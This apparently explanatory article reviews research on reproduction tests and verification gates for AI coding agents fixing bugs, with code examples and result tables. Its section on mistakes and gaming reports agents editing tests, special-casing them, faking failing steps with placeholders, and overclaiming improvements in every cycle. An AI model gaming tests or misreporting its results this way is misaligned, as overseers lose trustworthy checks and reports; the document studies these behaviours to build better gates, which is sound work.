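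A better check is to attack the patched program again. In *P2Patch*, Iranmanesh, Moradi Sabet and colleagues (2026) explain why, using a fix written by human developers for plexus-utils, a Java library that unpacks archives. A malicious archive could contain a file named `../escape.txt`, which the library would write outside the chosen folder. In 2016 the developers added a check that the file's full path starts with the folder's path. This stops the reported attack, so a test based on that attack would fail before the fix and pass afterwards.

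However, the check only tested whether the path started with the same characters as the folder's path. If the folder was `/tmp/x/target`, the library would also write to `/tmp/x/target_EVIL/f`. The developers had understood the attack and put the check in the right place, but they didn't check that the folder's name ended where it should. They corrected this more than nine years later by requiring a slash after the name. A test that tried a neighbouring folder with a similar name would have exposed the mistake.

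P2Patch tries to find such gaps automatically. One agent must write a working attack on the vulnerable program, and a second agent patches the program until the attack fails. The first agent then looks for a different attack that exploits the same weakness in the patched program. If it finds one, the second agent must block that attack too, and the process continues for up to four rounds. Neither agent can change the other's work.

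In 41 runs on a set of 101 known vulnerabilities in C, C++ and Java programs, the attacker got past a patch that had blocked the original attack. Some of these new attacks may have been slight variations of the original, because the system checked that each attack worked but not that it was new. Even so, all 41 patches had passed a valid reproduction test and still left the program open to attack.

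Iranmanesh and colleagues also measured how much each step helped, using attacks that people had written separately and the agents never saw. All versions used Claude Haiku 4.5. The table shows the average share of these attacks that the patches blocked. The last column covers 40 vulnerabilities where some attacks still worked after the developers' official fix.

| What the patching agent had | Attacks that the official fix blocks | Attacks that the official fix misses |
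|---|---|---|
| A description of the weakness | 78.1% | 42.1% |
| The description and one working attack | about 80.8% | 47.1% |
| The description, one working attack and any new attacks on its patch | 84.7% | 62.5% |

Comparing the first two rows comes close to the missing trial of requiring a reproduction first. In one version the agent could start patching immediately, and in the other it could not continue without a working reproduction. The requirement brought a small improvement that could easily be chance (p = 0.29 and 0.50). Adding new attacks on the patch brought a larger improvement that is unlikely to be chance (p = 0.002 and 0.016).

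The comparison is slightly biased against the reproduction requirement because a run without an accepted patch scored zero. In two runs the agent never reproduced the vulnerability, and human reviewers rejected the patch from a third. Those three runs could have lowered the average in the middle column by at most three percentage points. That is enough to hide a modest benefit from the first reproduction, but the zeros also reflect a real drawback of requiring one. The full process, including the extra attacks, cost $2.09 per vulnerability, compared with $0.45 for patching from the description alone.

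## Tests that fail for the wrong reason

P2Patch accepts an attack only after it has worked on the vulnerable program, which gives the patching agent a confirmed attack to stop. An ordinary failing test may not reproduce the bug, because it can fail for unrelated reasons.

A test fails for the right reason if repairing the reported defect, and changing nothing else, would make it pass. In the price program, the test that expects 1250 from `total(["1,200", "50"])` fails for the right reason because it will pass once `parse_price` can read a comma. A test that would still fail after that repair fails for the wrong reason.

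Testing tools report their result to other programs as an exit code, which is zero if every test passed and nonzero otherwise. The reported crash, a spelling mistake in the test and a missing library all give a nonzero code. Reading the error message helps tell them apart, but it can't expose the mistake in the test that expects 1260, because that test stops at the customer's crash before checking the result.

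Researchers come closer to the definition by also running the test on the reference fix, but a test that fails before the fix and passes after it (fail-to-pass) can still mislead. The reference fix may add functions, reword messages or settle a question that the report left open, and any of these can make a test pass. Ahmed and Shinnar (2026), in *Reproduction Test Generation for Java SWE Issues*, describe a borderline case from the Java library Jackson. When a program asked for an empty text, a method returned "nothing" the first time and an empty array the next. The reporter wanted the same value each time and didn't mind which. The generated test required the same array object on both calls. The developers' fix happens to satisfy this, so the test is fail-to-pass, but a fix that returned a new empty array each time would fail it.

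### Five misleading failures

The examples below assume that the price program is in a file called `prices.py`. In the first one, the test cannot run at all:

```python
from shop.prices import total    # there is no folder called "shop"

def test_cannot_run():
    assert total(["1,200", "50"]) == 1250
```

This test fails before it reaches any of the program's code. If the agent corrects the import and runs the test again, it will see the real crash, so the mistake does little harm. The mistake does more harm if the agent corrects the import and edits the program in the same step, because it then never sees the test fail on the old code. An agent could even create `shop/prices.py` with a working copy of `total`, which would make the test pass while the shop keeps using the broken one.

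A test can also run and expect the wrong value:

```python
import prices

def test_wrong_value():
    assert prices.total(["1,200", "50"]) == 1260
```

After patch C, `total` returns 1250 and the test still fails. The agent may recheck the sum and correct the test. It may instead doubt a correct fix, as some agents at Google did, or change the code until it returns 1260. *Multi-SWT-Bench* (Kusama, Nakashima and colleagues, 2026) describes a real case from the search tool ripgrep, where the agent's test expected line numbers in the output but never switched on the option that displays them.

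Some tests check for something that only the planned fix will add:

```python
from prices import strip_commas    # does not exist yet

def test_new_name():
    assert strip_commas("1,200") == "1200"
```

The agent can make this test pass by writing `strip_commas`, even if nothing in the program ever calls it and the customer's basket still crashes. If the developers' fix happened to add a function with the same name, the test would count as fail-to-pass without ever running `parse_price`. Error messages can cause a similar problem. In another Jackson issue, the agent reused a helper that checks for a particular error message. Nothing in the report required that message, so the test still failed after the developers' fix.

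Missing names cause more trouble in Java because the program has to be built before any test can run, and one unknown name stops the build. Ahmed and Shinnar count such a build error as a failing test. On 150 issues from an internal IBM project, their system e-Otter wrote fail-to-pass tests for only six (4%), largely because it couldn't guess the names that the fixes would introduce. When they supplied names taken from the developers' fixes, it wrote them for 30 (20%). But 126 of the 150 issues were requests for new features. On the 24 bugs, it succeeded 46% of the time with the names, about the same as on public bugs without them. A reproduction test for a bug can usually call functions that already exist, so an agent has less reason to invent one.

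In the fourth example, the test replaces the faulty function with a stand-in, which programmers call a mock:

```python
import prices

def test_stand_in(monkeypatch):
    monkeypatch.setattr(prices, "parse_price", lambda text: None)
    assert prices.total(["1,200", "50"]) == 1250
```

While this test runs, `parse_price` always returns `None`, so the test fails with the customer's crash and no repair to `parse_price` can fix that. The agent can make the test pass only with a symptom patch that rewrites `total` so it no longer depends on `parse_price`, and `tax` would still crash. Stand-ins are useful for things like a payment service that a test shouldn't contact, but they have to behave like the original. *A Taxonomy of Failing Bug Reproduction Tests on SWT-Bench* (Filippelli, Taherkhani and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from the testing tool pytest, where the agent's stand-in for an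 output stream didn't behave like a real one.

Finally, a test can fail by construction:

```python
def test_placeholder():
    assert False    # to be written
```

After the red step, the agent replaces the placeholder with a real check, perhaps `assert prices.total(["1200", "50"]) == 1250`. The string `"1200"` has no comma, so this check would have passed on the old code too. The history contains a failure followed by a pass, as reproduce-first requires, but from two different tests.

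An agent can write a good test and then break it with a later edit. Kusama and colleagues describe an issue in the web framework Express where the agent's first test reproduced the failure. The agent then revised the test to satisfy the project's style rules, and the revised test no longer checked the reported behaviour. In another project, a late edit defined the same test twice, so the tests no longer compiled.

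### How often a red test is a bad one

Kusama and colleagues provide the best recent estimate. They asked four agents to write reproduction tests for 340 issues in eight programming languages, then ran the tests on the code before and after the reference fix. The table shows the share of issues at each stage for the two commercial agents.

| Agent and model | At least one test fails on the old code | At least one is fail-to-pass | Nothing fails after the reference fix either |
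|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Opus 5 | 89.1% | 79.4% | 65.3% |
| Codex, GPT-6 Astra | 84.1% | 69.1% | 56.5% |
| Claude Code, Sonnet 5 | 80.9% | 59.7% | 51.2% |
| Codex, GPT-5.6 Luna | 81.8% | 53.2% | 43.5% |

Among the issues that had a failing test, about one in nine had no fail-to-pass test with Opus 5, compared with about one in three with GPT-5.6 Luna. All four setups produced failing tests for almost the same share of issues, so checking only that a test fails misses most of the difference between good and poor test writers.

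The last column follows SWT-Bench's rule for success, which can penalise sound tests. An agent wrote four tests for Catch2, a C++ testing tool, and all four passed after the fix. But they changed the combined output that an existing test compares with a saved copy, so that test failed.

Results also depend heavily on the programming language. By the strict measure in the last column, Opus 5 succeeded on 82.5% of the Python issues but only 52.5% of the C++ issues and 50% of the Java issues. Each figure comes from only about 40 issues, but Python was above the overall average for all 12 combinations of agent and model. Most studies of reproduce-first use only Python, so they may overstate how well agents do this.

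### What goes wrong in the tests

Filippelli and colleagues sorted 435 invalid tests by cause. AssertFlip and the general-purpose agent OpenHands, each run with two small OpenAI models, generated the tests on SWT-Bench Verified, the human-screened part of SWT-Bench. Two researchers labelled every test independently, and a third settled the rare disagreements.

| | AssertFlip, GPT-4o-mini | AssertFlip, GPT-5-mini | OpenHands, GPT-4o-mini | OpenHands, GPT-5-mini | Total |
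|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests generated | 71 | 263 | 196 | 464 | 994 |
| Invalid tests | 28 | 45 | 180 | 182 | 435 |
| Mechanical failure | 10 | 20 | 127 | 101 | 258 |
| Faulty implementation of the test | 18 | 21 | 49 | 70 | 158 |
| Misunderstood requirement | 0 | 4 | 4 | 11 | 19 |

Mechanical failures account for 59% of the invalid tests. They consist of 120 errors in the test environment, 101 wrong uses of a library, 26 cases where the test expected the right output in a different format, and 11 missing tests or wrong file names. Of the tests with a faulty implementation, 65 never set up the conditions for the bug, 58 checked the wrong thing, and 35 used a wrong input or stand-in. Only 4% of the invalid tests came from misunderstanding what the report required.

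The better model reduced the share of invalid tests from 92% to 39% with OpenHands, and from 39% to 17% with AssertFlip. AssertFlip's tests were more reliable with either model, probably because it first writes a test that passes on the buggy code, which rules out mistakes such as a missing import. But AssertFlip also produced fewer tests. With GPT-5-mini, it produced 218 valid ones, compared with 282 for OpenHands.

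These counts don't show how often a red test fails for the wrong reason, because they cover every invalid test, including any that passed on the old code, which a red step would have caught. Some environment errors may have little to do with the test. In one issue from the astronomy library Astropy, for example, pytest rejected a command-line option before it ran anything.

Tests need a different check when no reference fix exists. *Benchmarking Coding Agents for Proactive Bug Fixing without Issue Reports* (Li, Deng and colleagues, 2026) presents Active-SWE, a benchmark in which agents look for bugs without a report, patch them and write a test for each. Another model judges the tests and is instructed to treat a test as ineffective if it only asserts the patched output, duplicates the program's own logic or checks behaviour unrelated to the bug. These criteria rule out the tautological tests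 that Böckeler describes, such as one that expects 50 because patch A returns 50.

With GPT-5.5, all the tests failed on the old code and passed on the agent's own patch in 87.5% of tasks. In only 65.5% of tasks, the judge also found that these tests reproduced every bug the patch fixed. For Claude Opus 4.8, the figures were 81% and 75%. Ineffective tests account for at most the gap between each pair of figures, which also includes tasks where the tests were good but missed one of the bugs. In a check against human experts, the judge's overall rate was 69% and theirs was 68%, but they may still have disagreed on individual tests.

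### Comparing the failure with the report

Several test generators use a language model to check whether a failure matches the bug report. *Issue2Test* (Nashid, Pradel and colleagues, 2025) was the earliest to make this its main aim. It runs each new test and classifies the outcome as a compilation error, a crash or a failed assertion, then uses a model to check whether the issue caused the failure. If not, it repairs the import or setup, or rewrites the assertion, and tries again up to 20 times. For an issue in Django, the first test failed because an example class it defined didn't belong to any registered application. Issue2Test classified the failure as irrelevant, repaired the setup and then got a failure that matched the report.

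With GPT-4o-mini, Issue2Test wrote fail-to-pass tests for 84 of 276 issues (30.4%). SWE-agent produced 46, and a version of it that also ran its tests on the old code and dropped those that didn't fail produced 53. Checking only that a test failed thus added seven valid tests. The increase to 84 is larger, but Issue2Test also gathers more information about the project first, so its check that the failure is relevant to the issue accounts for only part of the gain.

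The check can also be wrong. For an issue in Sphinx, the model called the failure a direct match with the report, but the test still failed after the reference fix. Like the test that expects 1260, it probably failed in a plausible way while requiring behavior that the fix doesn't provide. Issue2Test also has a riskier step, which prompts the model to modify any test that passes on the old code so that it fails because of the issue. The easiest way to comply is to change a correct expectation into a false one, and only the relevance check can catch that.

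ReProAgent is a more recent system that diagnoses the bug before writing the test. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *ReProAgent*, describe a review with three questions:

- Does the test target the behaviour in the report?
- Does the failure follow from the test's own logic, and not from a syntax error or a missing library?
- Does the error match the one in the report?

If the answer to any of these is no, the agent revises the test and runs it again. With GPT-5-mini, ReProAgent wrote fail-to-pass tests for 70.3% of 431 issues from SWT-Bench Verified and 58.4% of 267 from the smaller SWT-Bench Lite. OpenHands with the same model reached 62.4% and 38.0%.

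Zhang and colleagues also tested the system with parts removed, using the model Qwen3-Coder. Without the review and the feedback from running the test, the rate on SWT-Bench Verified fell from 60.1% to 22.9%. They removed both together, so the result doesn't show how much of the drop came from losing the review. Losing the feedback could also lower the rate, because an agent that never runs its test can miss even a spelling mistake. Removing the root-cause analysis lowered the rate by only 3.5 percentage points, which is weak support for Vincent's advice to diagnose before writing the test.

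Ahmed and Shinnar's Java system also runs each test and uses a model to check whether it fails for the right reason, revising the test up to ten times. On 250 public issues, this raised the number of valid tests from 76 to 100 (40.0%) with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 65 to 99 (39.6%) with GPT-5.2. The full version generates six tests per issue from different wordings of the report and uses the model to select one, which raises the rates to 43.6% and 46.4%.

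That last choice gives a rare measure of how well a model can tell a good failure from a bad one. For about 80 issues, some of the six tests were fail-to-pass and others weren't. Given the failure logs, Claude picked a valid test 64% of the time and GPT-5.2 did so 74% of the time. Newer models are probably better judges, but these results suggest that a model's approval is helpful rather than decisive, as does Google's review step, which barely improved the choice of patches.

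### What a bad test does to the fix

*Beyond Fail-to-Pass* (2026) measures how a bad test affects the repair. The researchers gave OpenHands, with GPT-5-mini, reproduction tests from four generators and compared the results with runs on the same issues without a test. They also ran the fail-to-pass tests against flawed variants of the reference fix and used the results to split the tests into two halves. The "lax" half accepted more of the variants that the developers' tests reject.

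| Test given to the agent | Attempts | Solved without the test | Solved with the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fail-to-pass, stricter half | 552 | 67.3% | 75.8% |
| Fail-to-pass, lax half | 552 | 69.5% | 69.5% |
| Not fail-to-pass | 474 | 44.5% | 40.9% |

The tests that weren't fail-to-pass lowered the success rate by 3.6 percentage points, or about 17 attempts. This loss is small and may partly be chance, but such tests didn't help in SWE-Doctor's comparison either. The issues with these tests were also harder, since their success rate was lower even without a test. An agent is therefore more likely to have a bad test on harder issues, where it most needs a good one.

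In one SymPy bug, the program left out the brackets around a fraction in a denominator, which changed the meaning of the formula. A wrong fix rewrote the formula so that the fraction disappeared, but left the faulty check in place. One misleading test checked for exactly this rewritten formula, so it failed on the old code, passed with the wrong fix and failed with the developers' fix.

The danger is greater when one agent writes both the test and the fix. In runs where OpenHands wrote both, both were wrong 19.9% of the time. If the errors were independent, both would have been wrong in only 10.6% of runs. *Beyond Fail-to-Pass* attributes the excess to a shared misreading of the bug report, which would make the wrong test pass on the wrong fix. Hard bugs probably explain some of the excess too.

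CoHarden, the paper's proposed system, blocks the agent from editing any source file until it has written a test, so that it can't base the test on its fix. CoHarden solved 69.4% of the issues, eight percentage points more than when the agent wrote the test and fix together. But CoHarden also strengthens the test over several rounds, so the gain isn't clear evidence for writing the test first.

### Mistakes and gaming

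An agent might write a bad test because it misread the bug report or because any failing test lets it continue. The second explanation matters most for models trained with reinforcement learning. If training rewards a model for getting past this check, `assert False` earns the same reward as a careful reproduction and takes far less work.

Researchers have documented many cases of agents gaming the tests they have to pass. *Truthgate* (2026) describes ImpossibleBench, which changes coding tasks so that no honest solution can pass the tests. Frontier models often passed anyway by editing the tests, writing special cases for them or redefining what "equal" means. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) separates two forms of this behaviour. In test-oracle tampering, the agent changes whatever decides whether the result is correct, such as an assertion or a saved output. In visible-test overfitting,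 it writes code that works only for the tests it can see. *FrogNano* (2026) also counts a symptom patch as gaming if it adds a catch-all error handler to suppress the reported failure.

None of these cases concerns the reproduction step, where the agent needs a test to fail. FrogNano's detector even ignores skip markers in scratch reproduction tests. The faked red steps in Böckeler's experiment are more similar, but her agents were building new programs, and she didn't test why the agents faked those steps.

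A mistake in the test can also lead the agent to game it later. *Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents* (2026) reports a finding from another benchmark, EvilGenie, that agents gamed their tasks more often when the task was ambiguous and the checks were defective or expected the wrong answer. An agent that has to pass a test expecting 1260 is in a similar position, because no correct fix will make the test pass.

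Most of the failures Filippelli and colleagues catalogued look like honest mistakes. They became much rarer with a better model, whereas gaming a gate might not, since a more capable model could be just as inclined to do it, or better at it. In 11 failed cases, the researchers added a sentence to the bug report about what the test had got wrong, such as the behaviour a stand-in had to imitate. AssertFlip then wrote a valid test in seven. This also suggests honest mistakes, because such a hint would help an agent that had been trying to reproduce the bug, though some of the seven might have succeeded on a second attempt anyway.

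Running the same agent on the same bugs with and without the failing-test requirement would give better evidence. Mistakes should be about equally common in both conditions, so if placeholders and false expectations appeared mainly when the agent needed a failing test to continue, gaming would be the more likely explanation. The edits between the failing test and the final pass would also help distinguish the two, because an agent that planned to replace its test has to change what the test checks.

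Another option is to adapt the idea behind ImpossibleBench and give the agent a report of a bug that someone has already fixed. A test that accurately reproduces the reported scenario must then pass. A careful agent would report that it couldn't reproduce the bug, as Stainer's skill requires, though a confused one might still write a broken test. But if the agent wrote failing tests much more often when a gate required them, and described them as reproductions, misreading the report would be a poor explanation.

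## What a gate can check and what it costs

A gate doesn't have to distinguish mistaken tests from deceptive ones if it stops both, but its verdict must be independent of the agent's. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes an experiment in which the gate relied on the agent's verdict. The agent claimed an improvement in all 54 cycles, so the gate accepted all 54, although 56% of the measured changes were zero or negative. *IACDM* (2026) makes the same point about gates borrowed from human teams, such as code review. These are social conventions that people can hurry or waive, so gates must be stricter for a model that tends to agree with whatever it sees.

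### The gate, step by step

A gate for bug fixes could make the agent change the test or the patch whenever a `require` line fails.

```
old = clean copy of the unfixed code
before = run(existing_tests, old)

test = write_test(bug_report)
red = run(test, old)
require red.failed
require red.completed
require red.stopped_at is an assertion or the reported error
require matches(red.output, bug_report)          # judgement
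lock(test)
allow_source_edits()

patch = the agent's changes to the source
require run(test, old + patch) passes
undo(patch); require run(test) fails; restore(patch)

second = write_second_trigger(diagnosis)         # judgement
require run(second, old) fails
require run(second, old + patch) passes

after = run(existing_tests, old + patch)
require everything that passed in before passes in after
```

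The table shows what each check would do in the price program.

| Check | Decided by | Stops | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test fails on a clean copy | program | a test that passes despite the bug | any wrong-reason failure |
| Run completes and fails at an assertion or the reported error | program | an import from a folder that doesn't exist | `assert False` |
| Failure matches the bug report | model or person | `assert False` | the test expecting 1260, which stops at the customer's crash |
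| Test is locked | program | a placeholder that the agent swaps for another test later | a test that was already wrong |
| Test passes on the patch | program | patch A, if the test expects 1250 | patch B |
| Test fails again without the patch | program | a test that now passes because the agent installed a library | any symptom patch that changes the result |
| Second trigger, such as `tax("1,200")` | model or person chooses it, program runs it | patch B | a patch that strips commas separately in `total` and `tax` |
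| Existing tests still pass | program | a patch that breaks tested behaviour | damage to untested behaviour |

*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* notes that a test runner can report success after finding no tests, so the gate should confirm that the new test ran. The program under test must also play no part in determining whether the test passed. *Patch correctness in automated program repair*, a November 2026 audit of 33 studies, describes early experiments in which the patched PHP interpreter helped determine the results of its own tests.

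Requiring a completed run removes many bad tests and few valid ones. Ahmed and colleagues analyzed 449 tests that their generator e-Otter wrote with GPT-4o. Of these, 406 failed on the old code, and 41% of the failing tests were valid (fail-to-pass). Among the failing tests, 88 hadn't run properly, and only eight of those were valid. Dropping all 88 would raise the valid share among the rest to 50%. Requiring a failed assertion as well would hardly raise that share and would lose another 46 valid tests. It would also reject every sound test of `total` in the price program, because the crash comes before the assertion.

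Half of the remaining tests would still be invalid, which leaves a lot of work for whoever compares the failure with the report. Ahmed and colleagues also tried GPT-4o for this job. It wrongly rejected 128 of the 449 tests that the projects' developers had written. Of the 176 tests it approved from an earlier generator, 49 were not fail-to-pass. Newer models should make fewer mistakes of both kinds.

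### Locking the test and trying wrong patches

Locking the test prevents an agent from weakening it to fit the patch. *Rebuild Dossier* (2026), which describes a system for rebuilding applications with agents, does this with a hook that blocks edits to a protected folder. It also reports a bug in a related hook that would have blocked edits to the files the agent had to change. The system records each run of the test-running hook in a small file, because a hook that silently stops working looks the same as an agent that never breaks the rules. A hook on the editing tool may miss changes the agent makes with a shell command, so it is safer for the gate to keep and run its own copy of the test.

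The lock causes trouble if the test is wrong. No correct patch can pass the test that expects 1260, so the agent needs a way to challenge it. *Introducing Consort* (2026) presents a framework that locks an approved list of tests and allows changes only when a later requirement replaces an earlier one. *ExecCritic* keeps the test fixed but lets the repairing agent submit a patch that fails it if the agent thinks the test is incomplete or wrong. For a bug fix, a sensible compromise is to unlock the test only if the agent gives a reason, and then repeat all the checks on the old code.

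The second trigger is the only listed check aimed at partial patches, and it depends on a correct diagnosis. The gate can also run the test on patches known to be wrong. *Agentic Synthesis against Counterexample-Supplemented Sketches* (2026) recommends that every gate include at least one check that fails a plausible wrong repair. In the price program, someone could keep patch A and reject any test that it passes. CoHarden, the system in *Beyond Fail-to-Pass*, generates such patches automatically by altering the agent's current fix. Some variants suppress the symptom, some fix only part of the bug, and some work only for the tested input. The agent then has to strengthen its test against the variants that still pass.

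The existing tests catch a different kind of mistake. The audit describes a study of 877 patches that had passed SWE-bench Verified's grading tests. When the researchers ran all the developers' tests, 68 of the patches failed. Existing tests can also help the agent reproduce the bug. *Can Old Tests Do New Tricks for Resolving SWE Issues?* (2025) describes a case in which SWE-agent patched the wrong function and spent 28 steps on test scripts that never reproduced the bug. When it had relevant existing tests to read, it copied how they called the program and wrote a working reproduction.

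Occasionally an existing test requires the buggy behaviour, so a correct patch has to break it. When screening bugs, *SWE-sweep* accepts new assertions in an old test but not changes to existing expectations, such as one that replaced the number format float16 with float32. A gate could similarly let the agent add assertions freely but require a person to approve any change to an existing one.

The gate should also report its own failures separately from bad patches. *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* (2026) describes a correct security patch that came with a good test. The developers had edited the same test file as the patch, so the evaluator couldn't add the developers' test and recorded the patch as a failure.

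### How many correct patches a test blocks

Any gate that uses tests to judge patches will accept some incorrect patches and reject some correct ones. Precision is the share of accepted patches that are correct, and recall is the share of correct patches that the gate accepts. A gate can reach high precision by rejecting almost every patch.

A gate can reject most of the correct patches along with the wrong ones, as the first experiment of this kind on SWT-Bench showed. In 2024, Mündler and colleagues had SWE-agent write both a patch and tests for each issue. They kept a patch only if it passed all the generated tests, including any that had failed on the old code. Precision more than doubled, to 47.8%, but recall was only 20%. SWE-agent had solved 50 of the 276 issues, so the filter kept roughly ten correct patches and discarded forty. Most patches were wrong at the time and somebody had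 to check each one, so the higher precision may have justified losing those correct patches.

Ahmed and colleagues later did much better with e-Otter++, which writes ten tests per issue. They filtered patches from five of the leading agents on SWE-bench Verified. For the top agent, which used Claude 4 Opus, the results depended on which model had written the tests:

| Tests written by | Precision before | Precision after | Recall |
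|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 74.2% | 78.8% | 72.6% |
| GPT-4o | 74.2% | 81.5% | 57.7% |

The filter would remove more correct patches than wrong ones. Out of 100 patches from this agent, the Claude tests would remove about 11 wrong ones and 20 correct ones, and the GPT-4o tests would remove 16 wrong ones and 31 correct ones. Choosing tests by precision alone would favor the worse set. The GPT-4o tests had higher precision because they rejected more patches of both kinds, but GPT-4o wrote at least one valid test for 58% of issues, compared with 72% for Claude.

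The audit therefore recommends that researchers report how many faults a check catches, how many correct patches it loses, how many cases it leaves undecided and what it costs. Its example comes from older repair tools, which produce a ranked list of patches for each bug. Across ten tools, one filter reduced the number of correct top-ranked patches from 176 to 127, while another raised it to 185. Losing a correct patch does little harm if the tool has another correct one higher on the list, but an agent with a single patch has no alternative.

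### A worked example

Let $p$ be the share of patches that are correct before the gate, $a$ the share of correct patches that a test accepts, and $b$ the share of incorrect patches that it accepts. Then recall is $a$, and

$$\text{precision} = \frac{pa}{pa + (1-p)b}$$

Suppose that 60% of an agent's patches are correct. For the tests, take the average rates that Lu and colleagues measured for GPT-5.6-sol, which accepted 50.2% of correct patches and at most 11.4% of incorrect ones:

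$$\frac{0.6 \times 0.502}{0.6 \times 0.502 + 0.4 \times 0.114} = \frac{0.301}{0.347} \approx 0.87$$

| Out of 100 patches | Correct | Incorrect |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 30 | 5 |
| Blocked | 30 | 35 |

The gate raises precision from 60% to about 87%, but it blocks 30 of the 60 correct patches, and nearly half of the patches it blocks are correct. Claude Opus 4.8 wrote more lenient tests, which accepted 76.5% of correct patches and at most 25.9% of incorrect ones. With those tests, precision would be about 82%, and the gate would block 14 correct patches instead of 30.

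As agents improve, the gate blocks more correct patches for each wrong one it stops. If 90% of patches were correct, the GPT-5.6-sol tests would block 45 correct patches for every nine wrong ones.

These numbers illustrate the trade-off but don't predict how a real gate would perform. The 60% is an assumption, and the acceptance rates are averages from a benchmark that leaves out easy tasks. A full gate should block fewer correct patches, because its checks on the old code would have rejected some of the tests behind those rates. It may also accept more wrong patches, because an agent keeps revising its patch until the test passes. A blocked patch isn't necessarily lost, since the agent can try again.

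The checks also take money and time. Ahmed and colleagues estimate that e-Otter++ costs $2.75 per issue with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and $1.80 with GPT-4o, including the trial patches it uses to choose a test. Most of that comes from writing ten tests and choosing between them, since a single test costs $0.11 to $0.17. In the SWE-Doctor comparison, each attempt at a whole fix with mini-SWE-agent cost about $0.23, though with newer models. In *ExecCritic*, the 120 runs that revised a patch needed 13 extra turns on average, not counting writing the test.

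### Bugs that resist a failing test

Some bugs appear only in some runs. In a race, for example, the result depends on which of two operations finishes first. The gate then has to run the test repeatedly. If the bug appears in a share $q$ of runs, the chance that unfixed code passes $n$ runs in a row is $(1-q)^n$. For a bug that appears in one run out of ten, unfixed code would still pass 20 runs in a row 12% of the time, and it takes 29 runs to bring that below 5%. The study of 877 patches counted a difference between a patch and the developers' fix only if one version passed all 20 runs and the other failed at least once. A gate could similarly require at least one failure on the old code and none on the patch, but rarer bugs require many more runs.

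Other bugs appear only in a particular environment, such as one version of a database or a customer's network. If the gate can't recreate that environment, the agent may write a stand-in for it, and the test is then only as reliable as the stand-in is accurate. Benchmarks contain few of these bugs. SWT-Bench excludes 311 issues, including some where web requests in the tests failed at random, the test setup was faulty or tests ran out of time. Results for ordinary bugs therefore probably overstate how well a gate would work for bugs that depend on their environment.

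Visual defects appear every time but are hard to express as an assertion. A test can check that a button is inside the window, or compare a screenshot with an approved one, but somebody has to decide what the page should look like.

Vague reports cause a similar problem because the agent doesn't know the right result. If a customer wrote only that "totals are odd", any expected value would be a guess, and the gate would require the fix to match that guess. Mündler and colleagues found that short issue descriptions were generally harder to turn into valid tests than longer ones. The best response is usually to ask the reporter what should have happened.

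### An exemption or a hard block

When the agent can't produce an acceptable test, a gate can block the fix. A hard block is simple and leaves no loophole, but it also stops good fixes for all the bugs just described. At Google, rejecting every patch without a test lost a third of the bugs for which the usual selector had chosen a correct patch.

A hard block may also lead agents to write fake tests. An agent that can't trigger a race condition can still write a test that fails, and it has no other way to finish the task. Nobody seems to have measured how often this happens, but agents already write many tests that check very little. *All Smoke, No Alarm* (2026) examined 86,156 changes that coding agents had made to test files and found weak or no explicit checks in 80.2% of them. Some of these changes edited only part of a file that may have had good checks elsewhere. New files are a fairer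 measure, and the share of them with strong checks ranged from 18% to 67% depending on the agent.

Alternatively, the agent could claim an exemption by choosing a reason from a short list, such as timing, environment, appearance or an unclear report, and attaching a record of what it tried. The patch would then be labelled "unverified" and sent to a person. Stainer's skill already requires that label for bugs the agent can't reproduce. *ExecCritic* has a simpler version. If the test-writing agent doesn't produce a test that fails cleanly in five attempts, the repairing agent's first patch goes forward without one.

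Agents could overuse exemptions, especially if requesting one is easier than reproducing the bug. An agent shouldn't be able to approve its own request, and the team should track how often agents give each reason. With those limits, allowing exemptions seems the better default when a person reviews the patch. A hard block makes more sense for patches that go live without review, where a wrong fix could do more damage than a delay.

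### Who should write the test

Having the fixing agent write the test takes the fewest resources. But as the OpenHands runs suggested, the agent may then misread the bug report the same way in both the test and the patch, and a gate can't catch a mistake they share.

A separate test-writing agent at least hasn't seen the patch. In *ExecCritic*, this agent works only from the bug report and the old code. The repairing agent writes a first patch without the test, then revises it using the test's output, but never sees the test's code. The table shows the percentage of issues solved, averaged over three runs.

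| Source of the test | Qwen3.5-35B repairs, SWE-bench Verified | GPT-5.6 repairs, SWE-bench Verified | GPT-5.6 repairs, SWE-bench Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| No test | 61.2 | 81.5 | 61.6 |
| Separate Qwen agent | 57.3 | | |
| Separate GPT-5.6 agent | 65.3 | 85.7 | 62.3 |
| Project's developers | 69.4 | 89.7 | 73.4 |

Using a separate agent to write the tests didn't help when that agent was weak at it. Only 22.2% of Qwen's tests were valid, and using its tests made the repairs worse. After Qwen was trained to write tests, 62.2% were valid and the same repairing agent solved 64.1% of issues. No agent in the experiment wrote both the test and the patch, so the experiment doesn't show how much the separation itself contributed.

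GPT-5.6's tests helped much less on SWE-bench Pro, where each issue typically requires more behaviours. The researchers suggest this is because a test for one behaviour leaves the others unchecked, which is also the reason for adding a second trigger.

The developers' tests did best, but the comparison favors them because the developers knew the fix when they wrote the tests, and the benchmark uses the same tests for grading. Someone with only the bug report would probably do worse.

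A person can also approve a test an agent has written, which takes less time. In *Introducing Consort*, the product owner can require a test of the whole application for a particular feature, and the agents can't replace it with a weaker one. For a bug fix, the reviewer's most useful job is to check the test's expected result against the bug report. The test that expects 1260 passes every automatic check on the old code, but a reviewer who adds 1,200 and 50 can quickly see that it is wrong.

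Judging whether a whole patch is correct is much harder, even for professionals. The audit cites a study in which 35 developers assessed 189 patches, and each patch received five independent judgements. All five agreed on only 118 patches.
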